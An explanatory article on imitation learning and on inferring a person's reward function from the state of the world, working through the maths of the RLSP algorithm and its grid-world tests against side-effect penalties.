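# Imitation learning by simulating the past: inferring goals from demonstrations without a given reward function

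## How a machine can learn from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from examples of someone else's behaviour. It suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to define as a score for a machine to maximise, such as driving and conversation (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The simplest method is to copy what the person did in each situation. In a smaller group of methods, the system starts from the behaviour, or only from the state of the world it left behind, infers what could have caused it, and uses that to learn how to act.

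Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, illustrate the indirect route with a house of cards. A visitor who walks into a room and finds a large one takes care not to knock it over. Lindner and Shah's explanation is that cards don't stack themselves, so somebody must have put a lot of work into the house and probably cared about it. Experience can't explain the visitor's caution, since the visitor has presumably never seen such a thing before, and neither can evolution, since hunter-gatherers did not come across houses of cards. Some visitors may want to knock it down anyway, but they still know that this would count as destruction, so a person can infer a goal without sharing it. The visitor didn't see anyone build the house and has to infer the builder's goal from a single state of the world, by imagining the past that led to it.

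### One room in the field's terms

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a room with a breakable vase, some carpet and a purple door. Alice has been walking around in the room for a while when a household robot arrives and has to act there too. Alice is the demonstrator, whose behaviour (or its results) supplies the evidence, and the robot is the learner.

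A state describes the room at one moment, including where Alice stands and whether the vase is intact. An action is something she can do in that state, such as stepping left. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, it might have Alice step left with probability 0.9 when she is on the square just before the vase. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that occurred, and the horizon is the number of steps over which the learner assumes Alice acted. The room's dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In this room, stepping onto the vase's square breaks the vase permanently.

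Features turn a state into numbers. In this room they are the number of broken vases, whether the walker is on carpet, and whether she is at a given door. A reward function scores states, and Shah and colleagues use the simplest useful kind, a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s;\theta) = \theta^{T} f(s)$$

Here $f(s)$ is the list of features and $\theta$ is the list of weights. Suppose Alice's weights are −0.5 for each broken vase, 0 for carpet and +1 for being at the purple door. Standing at the door then scores 1 if the vase is whole and 0.5 if it is broken. Researchers in this field usually use "inferring a goal" to mean finding a list of weights like this one.

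Designers who write the weights by hand forget things. If Alice asks the robot to go to the purple door, and the reward function covers only the door, the shortest path may run through the vase. Lindner and Shah point out that a cleaning robot rewarded each time it sweeps up trash can earn more by tipping the trash out and sweeping it up again. The robot can instead learn a reward function from people's choices between clips of its behaviour, but this is slow. Lindner and Shah report that training a simulated cheetah to run forward this way took 750 comparisons.

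### Copying the actions, or inferring what they were for

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as supervised learning on pairs of a state and the action the demonstrator took in it. The learner adjusts its policy to make those actions probable. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Learning from Observation*, write the objective as the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the demonstrated pairs. A policy that gives probability 0.9 to the step Alice took receives a penalty of about 0.11 for that pair, while one that gives it 0.1 receives 2.3. The learner never has to act in the room during training, which saves time and computation. However, the method is prone to compounding error, in which one mistake leads to a state that Alice never visited and so to further mistakes. A cloned policy also represents only the steps Alice tends to take around her vase, not the fact that she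 likes it.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated trajectories, then computes a policy that does well on it, using standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to collect reward). This tends to take a lot of computation, because each new guess at the reward function's weights requires recalculating how someone with those weights would behave. The result is also ambiguous, since infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

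The learner needs some account of how goals produce actions. Assuming that people always pick the best action would be a bad start, because a single slip would then rule out the true goal altogether. The usual assumption is milder. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

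$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Shah and colleagues' version also includes a bonus for randomness in later choices. That bonus is zero in the following example because the first step determines the rest of the walk.

Say the purple door is three squares ahead of Alice, the vase stands on the very next square, and the horizon is six steps. Walking straight on brings her to the door on step three, so she spends four of the six steps there and collects 4. But the vase is in pieces after all six steps, which costs her 6 × 0.5 = 3, and leaves a total of 1. Going round takes five steps, so she spends two at the door and collects 2, with the vase intact. The formula gives the detour a probability of

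$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 0.73$$

So this Alice still walks through the vase about one time in four, even though she cares about it. Doubling every weight increases the gap between the two totals from 1 to 2 and raises the probability of the detour to 0.88. The size of the weights therefore reflects both her preferences and how reliably she acts on them.

The learner runs the same calculation in reverse, from actions to weights. For an Alice who gives broken vases a weight of 0, the straight walk is worth 4 and the detour 2, so she takes the detour with probability 0.12. The Alice above takes it with probability 0.73. If the two Alices start out equally likely, seeing one detour shifts the odds by 0.73/0.12, or about six to one, which makes it 86% likely that she cares about the vase. Three separate detours would raise that above 99%. One careless walk through the vase would lower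 the probability again, but wouldn't rule out that she cares. Practical algorithms adjust the weights gradually, in whichever direction makes the demonstrated actions more probable, instead of comparing two hand-picked hypotheses, but they use the evidence in the same way.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a method, GAIL, that seeks the robustness of this approach with less computation. It learns a policy directly by training two neural networks against each other. One network is the policy, and the other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. In each round the learner acts in the environment, the discriminator trains on the new pairs alongside the demonstrator's, and the policy shifts towards pairs that the discriminator rates as demonstrator-like. The learner should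 end up visiting each state-action pair as often as the demonstrator does. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from policies that they had trained on each task's true cost function. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale where acting at random scores 0, even with few demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid it matched the demonstrator at every dataset size they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. Behaviour cloning did better on one task, Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations. A drawback of GAIL is that it needed about as many steps in the environment as learning from the true cost function had taken.

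### Two meanings of "without a reward function"

Lindner and Shah describe their algorithm as learning "without any human supervision or reward function", meaning that no designer supplies a reward function. The algorithm infers the function by learning its weights during training. Inverse reinforcement learning in general also infers its reward function. Behaviour cloning uses no reward function at any stage, either supplied or inferred.

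GAIL is hard to classify. Nobody supplies a reward, and Ho and Ermon present the method as a way to skip inferring one, but during training the discriminator's output serves as a reward. Burnwal and colleagues derive this reward for a fully trained discriminator, using a slightly different measure of mismatch from Ho and Ermon's. It is the logarithm of how much more often the demonstrator visits a state-action pair than the learner does. If the demonstrator visits a pair three times as often, the reward for that pair is $\ln 3$, about 1.1. The reward measures the gap between the two policies, so it is zero once the learner matches the demonstrator. At that point, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, the discriminator outputs 0.5 in all cases. Someone who wanted to move a GAIL-trained robot to a new house would have its policy but no description of the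 goal the policy was meant to achieve.

An inferred reward function can be reused in ways that a policy can't. People can read its weights, correct them, combine them with other weights, and use them to plan in a room that the demonstrator never entered. In Shah and colleagues' work, the designer specifies a reward for reaching the purple door, the learner infers from the room that broken vases are bad, and the robot plans with a weighted sum of the two. Their robot therefore does have a designer's reward function, and it infers only the part that the designer left out. The drawback is that an inferred reward function may be wrong, in which case the robot will competently pursue the wrong goal.

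### What the learner gets to see

In the detour calculation, the learner had a record of which step Alice chose. Often that record is missing, and the choice of method depends heavily on how much of the trajectory is available.

| Evidence | In Alice's house | Methods that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Full trajectories with actions | A log of her positions and of each step she chose | Behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning, GAIL |
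| States without actions | A film of her crossing the room | Adapted forms of inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL; cloning, once another model has filled in the actions |
| A single final state | The room as she left it | Goal inference from one state |

Actions can be hard to record. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a person who teaches a robot by moving its arm by hand, while the robot logs its joint angles as states and its joint torques as actions. A video of the same person doing the job with their own arm contains no torques. Recorded actions may also be of little use to a learner with a different body. For example, a slow robot can't repeat the actions of a fast one, though it may be able to pass through similar states.

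When demonstrations record states but not actions, behaviour cloning suffers most, because the actions are its training labels. One remedy is to let the learner practise on its own and use that experience to train a model that predicts which action links two successive states. The learner then uses the model to label the demonstrations with actions and clones the result. The other methods need smaller changes. Inverse reinforcement learning can still infer a reward function over states from a sequence of states, provided the learner allows for every action that might have connected them. Adversarial imitation can train its discriminator on pairs of successive states instead of state-action pairs.

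When the learner sees only a single final state, cloning has no actions to copy, and GAIL has hardly any record of how often the demonstrator visited each state. Inverse reinforcement learning can be extended to this case by treating all the earlier states and actions as unknowns. This differs from the older practice in which a designer picks a goal state and has the robot reach it. The state that Shah and colleagues give their robot is just how the room was when the robot started work. If the robot took that state as a target, it would try to preserve everything as it found it, even the crumbs. To separate what Alice cared about from what happened to be there, the learner has to know what the room would have looked like under other goals, and for that it needs the dynamics. Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows them, which they admit is unrealistic. But some such knowledge is hard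 to avoid, since a visitor who believed that cards sometimes stack themselves would have much less reason to think anyone cared about a house of cards.

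## Inferring a goal from the state a person leaves behind

One way to infer what Alice cares about from the room she left is to simulate what she would have done under every possible reward function, then keep the functions that could have produced the room as the robot found it. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) describe this procedure in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* and call it completely intractable. With colleagues, they developed an alternative called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). Like other inverse reinforcement learning methods, RLSP gradually adjusts its estimate of Alice's reward weights, but it does so to increase the probability of the observed state rather than the probability of her actions.

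In a simple example, Alice has to cross a room by one of two equally long routes. A vase stands by the exit on one route, and she breaks it if she goes that way. The reward has one feature, whether the vase is broken, with weight $w$. The vase can only break on the last step, so breaking it adds $w$ to the total reward only once. The robot arrives after Alice has crossed and sees an intact vase.

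### How the model Alice chooses

Shah and colleagues take their model of Alice from *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010). Suppose a learner knows only how many vases a demonstrator breaks and how much carpet they cross on an average walk. Many policies would fit those averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random of them, because choosing a less random one would mean assuming something the data don't show. They measure randomness by causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the demonstrator had seen by that point.

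The resulting policy is the Boltzmann-rational one, with a particular definition of value. The learner computes it backwards from the last step:

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$$

$$V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}$$

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s;\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

The last term is the average value of the next state $s'$, given the room's dynamics, and $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in a state before choosing an action. This planner sets $V$ to a soft maximum of the $Q$ values, which is a little higher than the largest $Q$, the value an ordinary planner would use. If a state has two actions, each with a $Q$ of 0, then $V$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which is the bonus for randomness in later choices.

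The word "causal" matters when the world contains chance. Suppose Alice can take a sure route worth 1, or a shortcut worth 5 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The shortcut is worth 0.5 on average, so the equations above have her take it with probability 0.38. A simpler model makes the probability of each complete trajectory proportional to its chance of occurring times the exponential of its reward. That model has her take the shortcut with probability 0.85, as if she could influence whether it pays off. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn against using the simpler model in worlds with chance for this reason.

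In a world without chance, the two models agree. Along any route, each step contributes $Q - V$ to the logarithm of the route's probability, and each $Q$ contains the next step's $V$, so all the $V$ terms cancel except the first. As Gleave and Toyer prove, the probability of a route is then simply the exponential of its total reward, divided by the sum of that quantity over all routes. In the bare room the safe route has a total of 0 and the other route has a total of $w$. An Alice with weight $w$ therefore leaves the vase intact with probability

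$$p(\text{intact} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{w}}$$

This is 0.5 if she doesn't care about the vase, 0.73 if $w$ is −1 and 0.27 if $w$ is +1.

When full demonstrations are available, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits the weights using a gradient equal to the demonstrator's average feature totals minus the totals that the current weights predict. If Alice breaks 0.1 vases per recorded walk on average and the model predicts 0.5, the weight on broken vases goes down. The method can work even with clumsy demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately noisy attempts at hovering. The resulting controller did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost. An earlier method did poorly because it looked for a cost function that would make the demonstrations optimal, and no such function existed.

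### The probability of the observed state

The robot sees only the last state, $s_0$. In RLSP's notation time runs from $-T$, when Alice started, to 0, when the robot arrives, and $T$ is the horizon. The algorithm adds up the probability of every trajectory that ends in $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{s_{-T},\,a_{-T},\,\ldots,\,s_{-1},\,a_{-1}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

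Each term of the sum is the probability of one possible past that ends in $s_0$. It multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probabilities of Alice's actions and of their results, which the dynamics $\mathcal{T}$ supply. The weights $\theta$ affect only the policy terms, since Alice's preferences don't change what her actions do to the environment, such as whether bumping into a vase breaks it.

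In the bare room, only the safe route ends with an intact vase, so the sum has a single term and $p(s_0 \mid w)$ is the $1/(1+e^w)$ from before. In a real room, many pasts could have led to the state the robot finds, so the sum has many terms.

### From one state to a gradient

To improve its guess, the learner needs to know how the probability of $s_0$ changes with the weights. Shah and colleagues work with the logarithm of that probability. The derivative of $\ln p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$. Applying this rule first to the whole sum and then to each trajectory $\tau$ inside it gives

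$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{p(s_0 \mid \theta)} \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

where both sums run over the trajectories that end in $s_0$. The term $\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$ is the gradient that inverse reinforcement learning would use if the learner had actually watched Alice follow $\tau$. The factor in front of it is the probability that she did follow $\tau$, given the room as it now stands and the current guess at her weights. RLSP therefore runs inverse reinforcement learning on every past that could have led to the room and averages the results, with more weight on the more probable pasts. As the weights change, so do the probabilities of the pasts, and the learner has to recalculate the average at every step.

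In the bare room at $w = 0$, the safe route is the only possible past, so it gets all the weight. Alice broke no vases on it, while the expected number under the current guess is 0.5. The gradient is $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, which pushes $w$ below zero.

The averaging matters when the observed state fits more than one past. Suppose there is no vase, and the routes differ only in that one crosses a carpet, on which Alice leaves no footprints. At a weight of 0, both pasts have probability 0.5. The gradient is $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ if she crossed the carpet and $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$ if she avoided it. The average is 0 at this weight and at any other, so RLSP infers nothing about carpets from a room that would look the same either way.

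The gradient for each past needs some care when chance is involved. Shah and colleagues derive it exactly:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} \Big( f(s_t) + \mathbb{E}_{s'_{t+1}}\big[\mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s'_{t+1})\big] - \mathcal{F}_t(s_t) \Big)$$

$\mathcal{F}_t(s)$ is the expected total of each feature that the model Alice accumulates from state $s$ at time $t$ until time 0. Each bracket compares this expected total before and after she chooses her action. The total after her choice averages over the action's possible outcomes, rather than using the one that occurred.

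Suppose the riskier route only brushes past the vase, and the vase falls one time in ten. Alice takes that route and the vase breaks. At $w = 0$ the model predicts 0.05 broken vases. The usual shortcut subtracts this prediction from the outcome, which gives $1 - 0.05 = +0.95$, as if Alice had meant to break the vase. The exact gradient is $0.1 - 0.05 = +0.05$, because she chose only a one-in-ten risk. The shortcut relies on averaging over many demonstrations, so that good and bad luck even out. RLSP has to evaluate each imagined past separately, so Shah and colleagues needed the exact gradient.

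### Summing over pasts without listing them

The number of possible pasts grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions per step (four moves and standing still) and 20 steps, Alice has $5^{20}$ possible action sequences, or about 95 trillion. RLSP avoids enumerating them by using dynamic programming, which stores partial results for each state and reuses them. This works because many trajectories pass through the same state at the same time, and what can happen from there doesn't depend on how Alice arrived.

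For a given guess at the weights, the learner first works backwards in time. It computes $Q$, $V$ and the policy from the equations above, and then the expected feature totals, starting from $\mathcal{F}_0(s) = f(s)$:

$$\mathcal{F}_{t-1}(s) = f(s) + \sum_{a,\,s'} \pi_{t-1}(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathcal{F}_t(s')$$

Let $g_t(s,a)$ stand for the bracket in the trajectory gradient, for action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$. The learner now works forwards from the start and keeps two quantities for each state. One is $p_t(s)$, the probability that Alice is there at time $t$. The other, $G_t(s)$, adds up the gradients collected so far along every path into that state, each multiplied by the probability of its path:

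$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,\,a} p_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)$$

$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,\,a} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \big( p_t(s)\, g_t(s,a) + G_t(s) \big)$$

The starting probabilities $p_{-T}(s)$ are part of the input, and $G_{-T}(s)$ is 0 everywhere. When the forward pass reaches the present, the gradient is $G_0(s_0)/p_0(s_0)$.

The bare room example can be worked through by hand if Alice's choice of route counts as one step. At $w = 0$, she takes each route with probability 0.5. The final feature total is 0 if the vase is intact and 1 if it is broken, so the expected total at the start is 0.5, and $g$ for the safe route is −0.5. In the forward pass, the intact state has probability 0.5 and $G = 0.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.25$. Dividing −0.25 by 0.5 gives −0.5 again.

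Each table takes a sum over every combination of state, action and next state, at every time step. The work for one gradient therefore grows as

$$T \times |\mathcal{S}|^2 \times |\mathcal{A}| \times d$$

with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $d$ features. Without chance, each action has only one result and the square disappears. A room of 25 squares and one vase has 50 states, because the vase can be intact or broken for each position of Alice. With five actions and 20 steps, each pass handles 5,000 combinations instead of 95 trillion sequences.

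The main obstacle is now the number of states, not the horizon. Ten vases in the same room make 25,600 states, and 30 vases make about 27 billion. If positions and speeds vary continuously, the learner can't list the states, so Lindner and Shah's later algorithm samples pasts with neural networks. Sampling can also take a lot of computation. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) works with a similar sum, over all starting points and all paths to a possible goal square. It cites earlier work that estimated the sum by simulating walks from random starting points, which took over 300,000 simulated trajectories for each goal.

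Gradient ascent is also no longer guaranteed to find the best weights when the learner sees only the final state. With full demonstrations, Ziebart and colleagues' problem is convex, so standard methods converge on the best weights. For a case where this fails, suppose there are three routes with a vase in the middle one, and a single feature that is +1 for going left, −1 for going right and 0 for the middle. An intact vase means that Alice went left or right. A strong preference for either side explains this better than indifference does, since a weight of 2 or −2 gives the intact vase a probability of 0.88, against 0.67 for a weight of 0. But at 0 the gradient is also 0, because the contributions from the two possible pasts cancel. Without a prior that favours small weights, 0 is therefore the worst possible weight, yet a learner that starts there stays there.

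### How much one intact vase is worth

In the two-route room, the gradient at any weight $w$ is $-e^w/(1+e^w)$, which is minus the probability that the modelled Alice breaks the vase. That probability shrinks as $w$ falls but never reaches zero, so a learner that only maximises the probability of the observed state will push $w$ towards minus infinity. The robot then infers from one intact vase that Alice would give up anything to protect it.

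A prior prevents this. Shah and colleagues used a Gaussian prior in their tests, and adding one to the algorithm takes a single extra term, the gradient of its logarithm. For a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and variance 1, that term is $-w$. The best estimate is the point where the two terms cancel:

$$-\frac{e^w}{1+e^w} - w = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx -0.40$$

An Alice with this weight would still break the vase 40% of the time, so the learner has moved only slightly from indifference. One intact vase doesn't justify much more, because an indifferent Alice would leave it intact with probability 0.5, and no weight can raise that probability above 1. The observation can therefore favour an Alice who cares over an indifferent one by at most two to one.

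The estimate depends on the layout of the room and the number of rooms. In the following table, every vase is intact, all routes within a room are equally long, and the weight is the same throughout.

| What the robot finds | Probability if Alice is indifferent | Gradient at $w = 0$ | Estimate with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room, one of two routes breaks the vase | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| Ten such rooms | 0.001 | −5 | −1.63 |
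| One room, one of four routes breaks the vase | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| One room, no route breaks the vase | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice didn't care about vases, she would be very unlikely to leave ten intact, so seeing ten intact vases lowers the modeled Alice's chance of breaking any one vase to 16%. If three of four routes avoid a single vase, an indifferent Alice would probably have left it intact anyway. If no route touches the vase, it survives whatever she wants, and the learner learns nothing about her.

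The observed state is thus evidence for a goal only to the extent that other goals would have made that state less likely. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain this in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact takes effort, so most reward functions would not lead to it, whereas a vase gathers dust under almost any reward function, so the dust is little evidence of what its owner wants. Effort is a useful shorthand, but a state can be evidence without it. In the bare room, the safe route is no longer than the other one, and the intact vase is still weak evidence of the person's goal. A basket of apples beside an apple tree is much stronger evidence, since someone with no interest in apples would hardly ever fill a basket by accident.

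A single estimate also doesn't show how uncertain the learner should be. For the two-route room, the full probability distribution over $w$, given one intact vase and the standard normal prior, has a mean of about −0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.91, down from 1 before the robot looked. The probability that Alice positively likes broken vases falls from a half to about a third, which is still too high to ignore. Shah and colleagues wrote a version of RLSP that samples weights from this distribution instead of finding the single best list. It was slower and noisier in their first experiments, so they didn't test it further. They suggest that a robot could use the full distribution to find the features it is unsure about and ask Alice about them.

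### What the learner has to know beforehand

The learner can draw these conclusions from one state only because it already knows so much, and the dynamics are the hardest thing it has to know. In the example where the riskier route breaks the vase one time in ten, an intact vase gives a gradient of about −0.003 at $w = 0$, since the vase would probably have survived either way. A robot that wrongly believed the route always broke the vase would compute −0.5 from the same observation, nearly 200 times too much. A robot that didn't know that dust settles by itself could take a dusty vase as a sign that Alice likes dust. The robot can't correct such mistakes from the observed state because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a single snapshot isn't enough to learn how a world works. The robot must also know which actions were open to Alice, since the calculation depends on what she could have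 done instead.

RLSP also needs a list of features, which Shah and colleagues write by hand. If broken vases aren't on the list, RLSP can't assign them a weight, however many intact ones are in the room. Letting the algorithm invent its own features would not solve the problem. Lindner and Shah note that it might then infer a reward function that gives 1 to the exact state it observed and 0 to all others. Such a function can explain any room, but it is useless for deciding what to do in the next one. A short list of sensible features rules it out in advance, so some of what RLSP appears to learn about Alice comes from the designer's judgement about what people might care about.

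The horizon determines how many chances Alice had to act differently. Suppose the robot assumes she crossed the two-route room ten times, and a broken vase still counts only once, at the end. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of routes, 1,023 break the vase. The estimate for $w$ moves from −0.40 to about −1.00, even though the robot sees the same vase. Someone has to tell the robot how long Alice has lived there, or at least make a reasonable guess.

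RLSP also requires Alice's starting state, or a probability for each state she might have started from. In Lindner and Shah's example, Alice walks out of San Francisco airport, and the flight she must have taken depends on whether she started in New York or Tokyo. In the bare room, suppose there is an even chance that she started on the far side and never had to pass the vase. Finding the vase intact raises the probability of the far-side start from one half to two thirds, because that start could not have led to a breakage. The gradient is 0 for the far-side start and −0.5 for the safe crossing, which has the remaining probability of one third. The average is −0.17, and the estimate shrinks from −0.40 to −0.16. Starting states in which the vase was already broken drop out of the sum, because Alice cannot mend a vase in this room.

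## Tests of goal inference in small grid worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five grid worlds, which they designed to show what the method can and can't do. Inferring Alice's weights from the room and having the robot plan with them would be a poor test, because the robot would usually stand still. RLSP looks for weights under which Alice would have ended up in the observed state, so that state tends to get the highest score, and the robot is already in it.

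They therefore gave the robot a task as well. For each world they wrote a true reward function and a specified one that usually leaves out part of the true one, as a forgetful designer might. The robot plans with the sum

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

and its score is the true reward it collects, as a fraction of what the best policy would collect. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the task counts against the inferred preferences. Take the earlier six-step walk to the purple door, which earns 4 by the straight route and 2 by the detour. If the learner has inferred a weight of −0.40 on broken vases, six steps with a broken one cost 2.4. The robot then takes the detour whenever $2\lambda > 4\lambda - 2.4$, which means any $\lambda$ below 1.2. With an inferred weight of −0.16, $\lambda$ would have to be below 0.48.

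Shah and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for every method, including the ones they compared with RLSP. This makes the comparison fair, but the tests provide little evidence about whether the inferred weights are the right size, because a weight with the right sign is often good enough once someone has adjusted $\lambda$ to suit it. A robot in a real house would have no true reward function to tune $\lambda$ against.

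### The methods RLSP competed with

The simplest alternative is to follow only the specified reward. Another is to add a penalty that grows with the distance between the current features and those of the observed state.

Relative reachability is a more careful penalty that applies when the robot makes states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines a state's reachability, in the undiscounted version that Shah and colleagues used, as the highest probability of ever getting there under any policy. In a room with 25 squares and one vase, breaking the vase lowers that probability from 1 to 0 for the half of the 50 states in which the vase is intact, because no policy can mend it. The method requires knowledge of the room's dynamics but not a list of features.

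Neither penalty involves any estimate of what Alice wants. The following results are for a learner that knows where Alice started.

| World | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
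| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

### Vases and trains

In the room with the vase, a robot that follows the specified reward breaks the vase on its way to the purple door. Both penalties and RLSP prevent this. RLSP infers the expected negative weight on broken vases. It also mistakenly infers a small positive weight on carpets, because the paths that Alice could have taken to the top door usually cross one, but this does no harm here.

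The toy train tests whether a method can tell the robot's effects from things that happen anyway. The train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. Under the deviation penalty, the robot breaks the train immediately, because a train that has moved differs from the observed state in two location features (the square it left and the square it is on), while a train stopped in its original place differs only in being broken.

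Relative reachability avoids this problem because the train would have moved even if the robot had done nothing, whereas breaking it is irreversible. RLSP puts a negative weight on broken trains and no weight on any particular location, because a preference about locations doesn't help explain the observed state. So far, relative reachability does as well as RLSP while assuming much less about Alice.

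### Apples and batteries

The apple world has three trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The specified reward is zero everywhere, so it gives the robot no goal. RLSP infers a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative weight on apples still on the trees, and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. The robot then harvests apples.

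A penalty can't produce this behaviour without a task reward. It only subtracts, so the best possible total is zero, which the robot gets by doing nothing. RLSP's robot acts in this world because three apples in the basket score higher than two, so it can reach a better state than the observed one.

In the battery world, the train no longer breaks, but it stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. There were two batteries when Alice started. When the robot arrives, one remains and the train is still running. The true reward is for keeping the train running and being at the purple door. The designer specifies both in the easy version but only the door in the hard version.

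Using a battery is irreversible, so both penalties count it as damage. In the hard version, the specified reward gives the robot no reason to use the battery despite the penalty, so the train runs down. In the easy version, the specified reward is already correct, so adding a penalty can't improve the robot's behavior and may make it worse.

RLSP infers from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wants the train to run. The robot picks up the remaining battery and stays at the purple door except when it delivers the battery to the train. RLSP also infers that Alice dislikes batteries, because that would explain the missing one almost as well. This error is harmless in a world where batteries can only power the train, but the same reward weight would give the robot a reason to throw out spare batteries in a house with a bin.

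These two worlds are the best evidence that a robot can infer from the state of a room which changes people want, as well as which they don't. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether a robot should act on such inferences, because it may do the task it inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

### The vase that Alice never went near

RLSP fails in the room with the far-away vase. Alice starts in the bottom left corner, and the vase is far from her shortest path but in the robot's way. She would have had to walk a very long way to break it, so, as Shah and Krasheninnikov explain, walks on which she did add little to the probability of the observed state. RLSP therefore infers a weight close to zero for the vase, and the robot breaks it. Both penalties protect the vase because they don't depend on where Alice walked.

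Surprisingly, the failure disappears when the learner has less information about the starting state. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with a uniform prior, which makes every starting state equally likely. Alice might then have started at the purple door, and her shortest path from there to the black door would have gone through the vase. RLSP therefore treats the intact vase as evidence that she avoided it, and the robot goes around it.

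In the two-route room, the estimate weakened from −0.40 to −0.16 when there was an even chance that Alice never had to pass the vase. In the far-away room, the learner that knows her starting state is almost certain that she never had to pass the vase, so it infers almost nothing. Uncertainty about her starting state therefore weakens the inference when Alice did face a choice, but leads the learner to make an inference even when she didn't.

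In the far-away room, Alice started in the corner, so the vase's survival is almost no evidence about her preferences. A weight near zero is a fair estimate, but it causes problems when the robot plans as if it had learned that Alice doesn't care about the vase. The version of RLSP that samples weights could distinguish Alice's indifference from the robot's ignorance, and Shah and colleagues suggest using it to make the robot risk-averse.

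In the other worlds, the uniform prior changed the weights without spoiling the behaviour:

- In the vase room, the negative weight on broken vases shrank, because many of the added starting states gave Alice no chance to break one. The mistaken liking for carpets went away, since many of the newly included paths don't cross any.
- In the toy train world, the weight on broken trains became slightly more negative, perhaps because an Alice who started closer to the train would have had more chances to break it.
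- In the apple world, the weight on apples in the basket fell, because one or two might have been there before Alice started. The robot still harvested them.
- In the battery world, RLSP picked up a near-zero positive weight on the train losing its charge, but the robot still delivered the battery.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the prior doesn't need especially careful design. That seems fair for these worlds, where the uniform prior kept four good results and fixed a bad one.

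### Getting the horizon wrong

Shah and colleagues also varied the horizon that RLSP assumes for Alice, while holding the robot's own planning horizon fixed. They used the uniform prior here because a wrong horizon often makes a known starting state incompatible with the observed state.

Performance gets worse if the assumed horizon is too short, because even a record of only one or two steps would be consistent with many different goals.

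Assuming too long a horizon has opposite effects on the two kinds of preference. It strengthens the evidence that Alice wants to keep the vase, as it did in the two-route room when the robot assumed ten crossings. But according to Shah and colleagues, a learner that believes Alice had 100 steps will infer that she can't have cared much about apples, because she collected only two.

A simplified apple world shows how large the effect can be. Suppose Alice has some number of chances to put an apple in the basket, each apple in the final state adds $w$ to her total reward, and the robot finds two apples there. With a standard normal prior, the best estimate of $w$ is about +0.29 if she had three chances and about −2.95 if she had 100. In the second case, the robot concludes that Alice avoids picking apples, even though there are two in the basket.

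Inference in the battery world gets worse for a different reason. If Alice had been acting for 100 steps, the only explanation for the observed state is that she waited until the 98th step to put the battery in the train, and hardly any reward function would lead her to do that.

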